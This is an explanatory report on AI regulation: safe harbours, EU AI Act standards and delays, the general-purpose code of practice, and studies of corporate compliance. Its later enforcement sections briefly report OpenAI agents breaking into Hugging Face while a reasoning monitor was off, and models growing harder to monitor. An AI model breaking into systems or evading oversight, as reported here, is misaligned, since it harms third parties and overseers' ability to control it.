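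**In a state with no AI statute**, the family could sue for negligence. The company would show the jury its risk assessments, test results and policies, and call an expert to testify that it had followed the leading federal guidance. The family's lawyer would ask for the same records. If they show that staff had identified eating disorders as a risk and decided to accept it, the records kept under that guidance would help the family. If they don't mention eating disorders at all, the lawyer could question the value of the assessment. The lawyer could also argue, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case, that a filter for such conversations was cheap and available even if few competitors used one.

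The framework therefore matters most in court, where no legislature has given it a role, and its value there depends on how the company used it.

### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

Critics of safe harbours say that a company can write a policy, hire a consultant to compare it with the NIST framework and claim protection without changing its product. AI frameworks are especially vulnerable to this because they set no pass marks.

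In Texas, the defence requires the company to have discovered the violation, so a compliance programme that exists only on paper and never finds anything gives no protection. This is a good answer to the critics, but the law has another gap, because the wording of the defence doesn't require companies to try to fix the violation. The attorney general can't sue a company that fixes a violation and documents the fix within 60 days of being notified, so the defence is useful mainly to companies that didn't or couldn't fix the problem. A judge might infer a duty to try, but legislators could easily have written one into the law.

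Some cybersecurity laws are better designed. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they create, maintain and comply with a written programme that follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity or ISO/IEC 27001. They have a year to catch up when the framework changes. A 2021 federal law on health data requires the regulator, when setting fines, to consider whether a company had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months, so a policy written after the breach doesn't qualify.

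It is unclear whether these laws improved security. Courts appear to have applied Ohio's defence rarely, partly because many data breach lawsuits settle or fail for other reasons first. Comparing breaches at companies with and without a framework would prove little, because careful companies are more likely to adopt one, as with Cyber Essentials. Supporters can reasonably argue that a small business is more likely to start a security programme if a lawyer tells it there is a legal benefit, but this argument rests on incentives rather than measured results.

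Proposed AI bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would require more in return for protection from product liability lawsuits. Fryc reports that developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practice. They would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet covering training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial testing results. Businesses that merely use the systems would need only a risk-management framework, so the paperwork problem would remain for them.

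A legislature could go further and protect only companies that pass an independent check. California has just joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up state-recognised schemes for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale. Such a check would cost companies more than a self-assessment, and it would need auditors who could fail a client without endangering their own business. But it seems fair to require more than a self-assessment if the law is going to take away an injured person's claim against the company.

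## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

US state laws mostly refer to existing standards and frameworks, while the EU ordered new ones for its AI Act. The Act follows an approach the EU has used for many products since 1985, in which legislators set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies.

### How a standard gets legal effect

The Act's most detailed rules are for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

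Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, its training data must be "sufficiently representative" and its accuracy "appropriate", but the Act gives no numbers for either. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how standards are supposed to fill such gaps, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has six steps:

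1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular requirements. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** Experts in JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, write the text. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they can't vote.
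3. **Enquiry.** National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
5. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.
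6. **Presumption of conformity.** Regulators must now presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A regulator that disagrees has to show why.

Member states and the European Parliament can object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

A company may use its own methods instead of the standard, but it then has to demonstrate that they satisfy the Act. The maker of the hiring software would assess its own product either way, so the standard mainly saves it the work of demonstrating compliance. But a provider of facial recognition that doesn't fully apply harmonised standards needs an assessment from a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can skip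 it only if they also apply standards, or the Commission's own specifications, covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems.

Those specifications, called common specifications, are the Commission's fallback. It can write them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a standard, and a company that doesn't follow them has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. In its February reply, the Commission said it wasn't planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

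### EN 18286, from draft to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to a later-updated post by the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let urgent AI standards skip the separate final vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

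Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Both came more than three years after the original request.

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for, among other things, design and testing, data, risk management, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. The standard turns this list into requirements that an auditor can check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which is an overstatement given its narrow scope.

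The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies had hoped would be enough to comply with the Act, and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are usually the organisation's own. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants over 50, they lose a chance of a job, even though the vendor may still meet its sales targets.

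BSI (2026), which sells standards and certification, lists further gaps:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing equivalent |
| Design checks and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company selects |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company selects |
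| Monitoring each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting serious incidents to the authorities | Nothing equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing equivalent |

The two overlap more than the table shows. A company that has carefully done the impact assessments ISO/IEC 42001 requires will have much of the evidence it needs, but its certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

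Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a process standard, so the presumption would not cover the accuracy of the hiring software. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on a company's competence or resources. But a quality-management standard can hardly avoid requirements on competence and resources, because Article 17 requires them.

### What is still missing

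The Commission does not appear to have cited any other standard for the AI Act by early December 2026. The subjects still to come cover most of what a buyer or a job applicant would care about:

| Subject | Article of the Act | What the hiring company must decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which remaining risks to applicants are acceptable |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | How well each group of applicants must be represented |
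| Logging | 12 | Which events the software records |
| Information for users | 13 | What to tell employers about likely errors |
| Human oversight | 14 | What a recruiter must be able to see and overrule |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which tests to run, and what score is good enough |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which attacks the software must resist |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How to check and document all of this |

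Some products can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act instead of a harmonised standard. Otherwise, companies can work from draft standards, but these have no legal effect.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

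### The delay of 2026

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

In the recitals, which give the reasons for a law, legislators blame the postponement on the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and on delays in setting up national authorities. They say keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

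The delay will still have effects after it ends, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Many other systems will lose it too, because software companies update their products often, but companies will have reason to dispute which changes count as significant.

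In practice, the law came to depend on private drafting. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and when their committee fell behind on the standards, elected legislators postponed rules they had already passed. The regulation that postponed those rules also orders the Commission to request more standards for products that must satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws.

Governments and the Commission also contributed to the delay. Governments were responsible for the missing national authorities, and the Commission for the missing guidance. The Commission could also have prepared common specifications, but chose to keep supporting JTC 21 instead. Legally, the Act's rules could apply without a standard. When the Commission first proposed the delay, in November 2025, it wanted the start date to depend on its own decision that standards and other support were ready, with the later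 dates as a backstop. Legislators adopted fixed dates, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if JTC 21 is still drafting, unless legislators postpone them again.

An ordinary ISO standard takes about three years, and the committee was working on several at once, for a law that legislators were still rewriting when the work began. These conditions can explain the delay without sabotage, but companies with employees on the committee may benefit from the delay, which gives critics grounds for suspicion.

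### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which put civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" at more than half of the experts.

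Both figures could be roughly right, because a consultant with corporate clients might answer "independent". Outsiders can't check, because the membership list is on the committee's private platform and shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about each other's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics.

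Even a reliable count of members would be an imperfect measure of influence, because national bodies cast the votes and some employers pay for far more drafting time than others.

The Commission argues in its defence that the work needs technical expertise from industry, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also funds organisations that represent other interests. On average, it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for work on standards of every kind. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes ANEC's statement that its experts had contributed to the standard "from the beginning". The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length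 of the process and the cost of taking part.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position is legally coherent, but it provides openness too late, because readers can do little to change a standard once it is cited. The public enquiry comes earlier, but someone commenting on a draft can't see who argued for a clause or what the committee rejected.

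Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that EU judges had not decided whether the public interest might require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more transparent. The headline published two days later mentions only these suggestions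 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). They give official support to the complainant's main concern, but they aren't binding and give the complainant no new right of access.

### Paying to read the law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice explain why access to harmonised standards is so contentious. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed rock used in an Irish building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled for two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people need to be able to read the law.

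The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law. Since October this should include EN 18286, so a trade union or a rejected job applicant can ask for a copy. But the Court was ruling on requests for documents, and it didn't abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put them online for free. National bodies still sell them, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a German and English edition of the draft EN 18286 from €149.80.

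Standards bodies depend partly on income from selling standards, but the EU already gives them grants and could pay them to make the limited number of standards it cites in law free to access.

### Can a committee decide what is fair?

Harmonised standards had never been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Engineers can agree on how much weight a ladder should hold, but it is harder to decide whether hiring software discriminates, even with perfect measurements.

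Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It picks 45 men (40 qualified and five not) and 31 women (24 qualified and seven not). The software is fair by one common measure, equal error rates, but not by another, equal selection rates. The company can't satisfy both with these applicants unless the software is no better than chance at telling who is qualified.

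A standard can define both measures, specify how many applicants a test needs and require the company to publish the results, but it can't establish which measure should take priority or whether the employer's idea of "qualified" was fair. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts women at a disadvantage may be lawful if the employer can justify it, and judges assess the justification case by case.

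The Commission cites as safeguards its review of each standard, the right of member states and the Parliament to object, and its own power to write common specifications if standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Under its checklist, standards should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A rejected applicant also keeps her rights under equality law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act.

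These are good answers to the fear that a committee will formally rewrite people's rights. They don't address the practical problem that a small company will probably treat whatever the standard measures as its whole duty. And if the committee avoids every question of interpretation, the company has to choose its own pass mark, as it does under the NIST framework.

### The code for general-purpose models

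For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted a voluntary code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They started in autumn 2024 and published the code free of charge in July 2025, two months late but far sooner than any standard from JTC 21.

The code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. That chapter's ten commitments include writing a safety framework, assessing risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents.

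Under Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, companies have to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains what this means and includes a detailed checklist.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

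| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | The Commission | Independent experts, for the general-purpose code |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |
| A company that doesn't follow it | Must show that it meets the Act by other means | Must justify an equivalent solution | Must show that it meets the Act by other means |
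| Position in December 2026 | One cited for high-risk AI | None planned as of February | In use for general-purpose models |

The difference between the first and third columns is smaller than it may seem. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, and a signatory can rely on it in dealings with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. But if the office doubts that a signatory complies with the Act, the signatory can't invoke a legal presumption of compliance.

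The Commission could originally have approved the code through a legal act, giving it general validity across the EU. The July 2026 regulation removed that power because legislators considered formal approval not strictly necessary for a document with such limited legal effect. Companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act, but the Commission can no longer extend the code to them this way.

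## Compliance and enforcement under voluntary commitments and statutes

A company that signs a code of practice may not follow it, and one that does follow it might have behaved the same way without signing. Researchers have measured several times whether companies comply, but hardly anyone has measured whether signing changes what they do. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies such as AI.

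### The missing comparison group

To find out what a standard achieved, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose some companies adopt a standard for AI agents, and an evaluator counts harmful events per million tasks before and after. The numbers here are invented:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted the standard | 10 | 6 | −4 |
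| Companies that did not | 14 | 11 | −3 |

In the second year, adopters had five fewer events than the other companies, and four fewer than they'd had themselves a year earlier. But the other companies also had three fewer events than the year before, perhaps because everyone had switched to better models, so the standard prevented at most one event. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

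Lane recommends such comparisons because companies that volunteer for a standard often differ from those that don't. They may have more staff or more cautious managers, or their own engineers may have written the standard around what they were already doing. In the table, adopters had fewer harmful events even before the standard existed. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes a constant difference like this, but the result is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. If the adopters were also about to double their safety teams, the remaining difference of one event could be due to that.

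The leading AI developers are especially hard to study this way because there are only a few, and most made the same promises at about the same time, leaving hardly any to compare them with. They also don't publish comparable counts of harmful events. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Lane cites a US task force that proposed spending $5 million a year, about 1% of the budget, on outside evaluation of a research programme costing $2.6 billion over six years.

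Most studies therefore ask whether companies did what they had promised, or what the law required.

### Promises to governments

Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 sets of AI principles, guidelines, standards and similar soft law published between 2001 and 2019. One of the researchers, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, told Tech Monitor that about 70% did not publicly disclose any enforcement mechanism. Some of these may have had undisclosed ones. About 90% of the 634 dated from 2017 to 2019, so the survey mainly describes the early rush to publish ethics principles, not the more detailed standards that followed.

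The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no enforcement mechanism either. Seven companies agreed that July to eight commitments on matters such as testing by outsiders, security and research on social risks. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

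The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. Results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies that made neither could pass automatically; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero, though a reward works only if people know about it |
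| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, but full disclosure could help a thief |

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. But at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on protecting weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

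Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta got the point for the commitment to "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said what would be enough.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. The two groups signed only two months apart, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show whether the promises changed anything.

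The commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were easier to check because they specified a document and a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one during 2025. xAI released only a draft in time for Paris, then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

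Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. The companies may still have kept their promises, because the Seoul text committed them to much less than a nuclear regulator, for example, would require.

The latest commitments date from autumn 2026. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI and other developers agreed to stronger internal oversight and independent audits under a non-binding framework from the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated an early version and later called the result "a start". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said developers would have to make the commitments more specific.

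Two months is too short a time to establish a compliance record under the new framework. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show they have been met, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. On that schedule, the first reports would be due around the end of March 2027.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the women's ratio is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign,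 but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

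The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they could count the employers that complied but not the employers that were required to.

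The 5% of employers that published an audit can't be compared with the 53% average for the White House commitments, because all 16 companies in that study had signed the commitments, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This may have been rational, because a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

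Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for more audits and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked information on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. In the example above, if another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none were selected, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

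In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

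The choice of companies was a more basic mistake. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that had published nothing. The city fully accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because the department had rarely looked for it.

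Enforcement may become stricter. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The department also has more money and staff, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

Some employers changed their behaviour without any enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some to avoid automated tools altogether. This might have protected applicants from biased software, but it might also have exposed them to biased recruiters, and no law requires audits of recruiters.

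### California's first year

California's SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but the companies it covers are larger and far more closely watched. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the models requiring the most computing power have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside evaluators.

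A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Much of this was already in system cards, but companies can no longer wait until after the launch to publish it. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe in general terms what they left out.

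Ziosi and colleagues, in a Carnegie Endowment report, call the approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and the state checks it. A year after the law passed, California still had to settle important details, such as how much a framework should contain. No public count of compliance appears to exist. Part of the difficulty, as in New York City, is knowing which companies the law covers, because it applies above a threshold of computing power and many companies don't disclose how much they use. New York State's RAISE Act should make counting easier, since large developers have to register, according to The Paypers (November 2026).

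The first prominent allegation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex after rating it a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because the law holds each company to its own text, a company can defend itself by citing ambiguity in what it wrote.

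Employees often know better than any outsider whether a company is following its framework. SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not those who report to outside evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball summarises. One said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken its policies. An employee who wants SB 53's protection has good reason to report to the attorney general rather than to an evaluator.

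### Who can punish a company?

| Authority | Legal ground | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Usually no fine for a first violation, but an order that carries fines if broken |
| Florida's attorney general | Deceptive or unfair business practices | $10,000 per violation |
| California's attorney general | SB 53: missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements, or breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
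| New York's attorney general, from January 2027 | RAISE Act, on similar grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Commission | Breach of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Deception law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal risk. The FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has long applied this test to privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about who could see their information, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

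A safety promise could work the same way if it were as specific as accessiBe's claim about WCAG, but most of the White House commitments were much vaguer. It is also unclear whether customers relied on the promise, since few people read a developer's commitments to the government before choosing a chatbot.

Under SB 53, California has to prove only that a company failed to follow its framework, not that anybody relied on it. But the penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the law to treat it as large. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%.

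The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its removal from the market. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving false answers or refusing access.

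### OpenAI and Anthropic under investigation

The Hugging Face break-in is testing most of these powers at once. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October. Duball reports that OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, and also cites reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers.

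Bonta had unusual leverage because a year earlier he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was also looking at whether AI companies were complying with consumer protection, data security and other state laws. An attorney general can enforce an agreement like OpenAI's without showing that anyone was deceived or that an incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. State officials said this incident had not met it.

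On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke in and that it wasn't running its reasoning monitor on the tests. It is for a court to decide whether the safeguards were legally inadequate and whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The warning signs that staff noticed in May are likely to feature heavily in the argument about foresight.

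Official statements also need checking. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, about a group of 15 states, describes the model as one that OpenAI "released" in July. The difference matters because some legal duties begin only when a company releases a model.

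Florida's case is closer to ordinary deception law. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims that include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. These are also allegations. If Florida wins on deception, it will have made OpenAI pay for its public statements about safety without relying on an AI statute.

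The Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to a report that Uuk summarises. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the Act, and a request for information does not imply that one did.

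Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to make the Commission go further if necessary, with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the Commission to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. That request deserves at least as much attention as the call for fines, because New York City had the power to fine employers but found only one problem where state auditors found 17.

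### Do penalties make companies promise less?

If a regulator can punish a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers will want it to make fewer and vaguer ones. The withheld audits in New York City are the clearest evidence that legal risk discourages disclosure. Meta also cited legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing to sign the EU's code of practice.

Leading developers now write separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its own older policy. Having two documents lets a company keep ambitious goals without giving the state a reason to sue whenever it misses one, but readers have to work out which promises are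 enforceable.

Competition can weaken promises too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It said it made little sense to bind itself while rivals raced ahead. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework, but it requires the company to publish and justify any important change within 30 days. This may deter companies somewhat, because the justification could be embarrassing.

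### Can a statute preserve weak practice?

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a narrow bias audit can be mistaken for a comprehensive one. The law requires auditors to compare applicants by race and sex, but not by age or disability, both of which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. Auditors have little commercial reason to test for more than the law requires, and the city would have to change its rules to make them do so. News outlets nevertheless described the law as forcing companies to prove that their software was free of bias.

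A weak statute could replace a stronger promise. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company could therefore argue that a new law requiring it to publish a security policy had ended its promise to protect model weights.

California tried to avoid fixing practices too early by leaving the details to companies, and its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year from 2027. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma, acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. But practices can also become fixed under flexible laws. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws, and if California accepts vague frameworks in the first few years, companies will have little reason to write more precise ones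 for anyone else.
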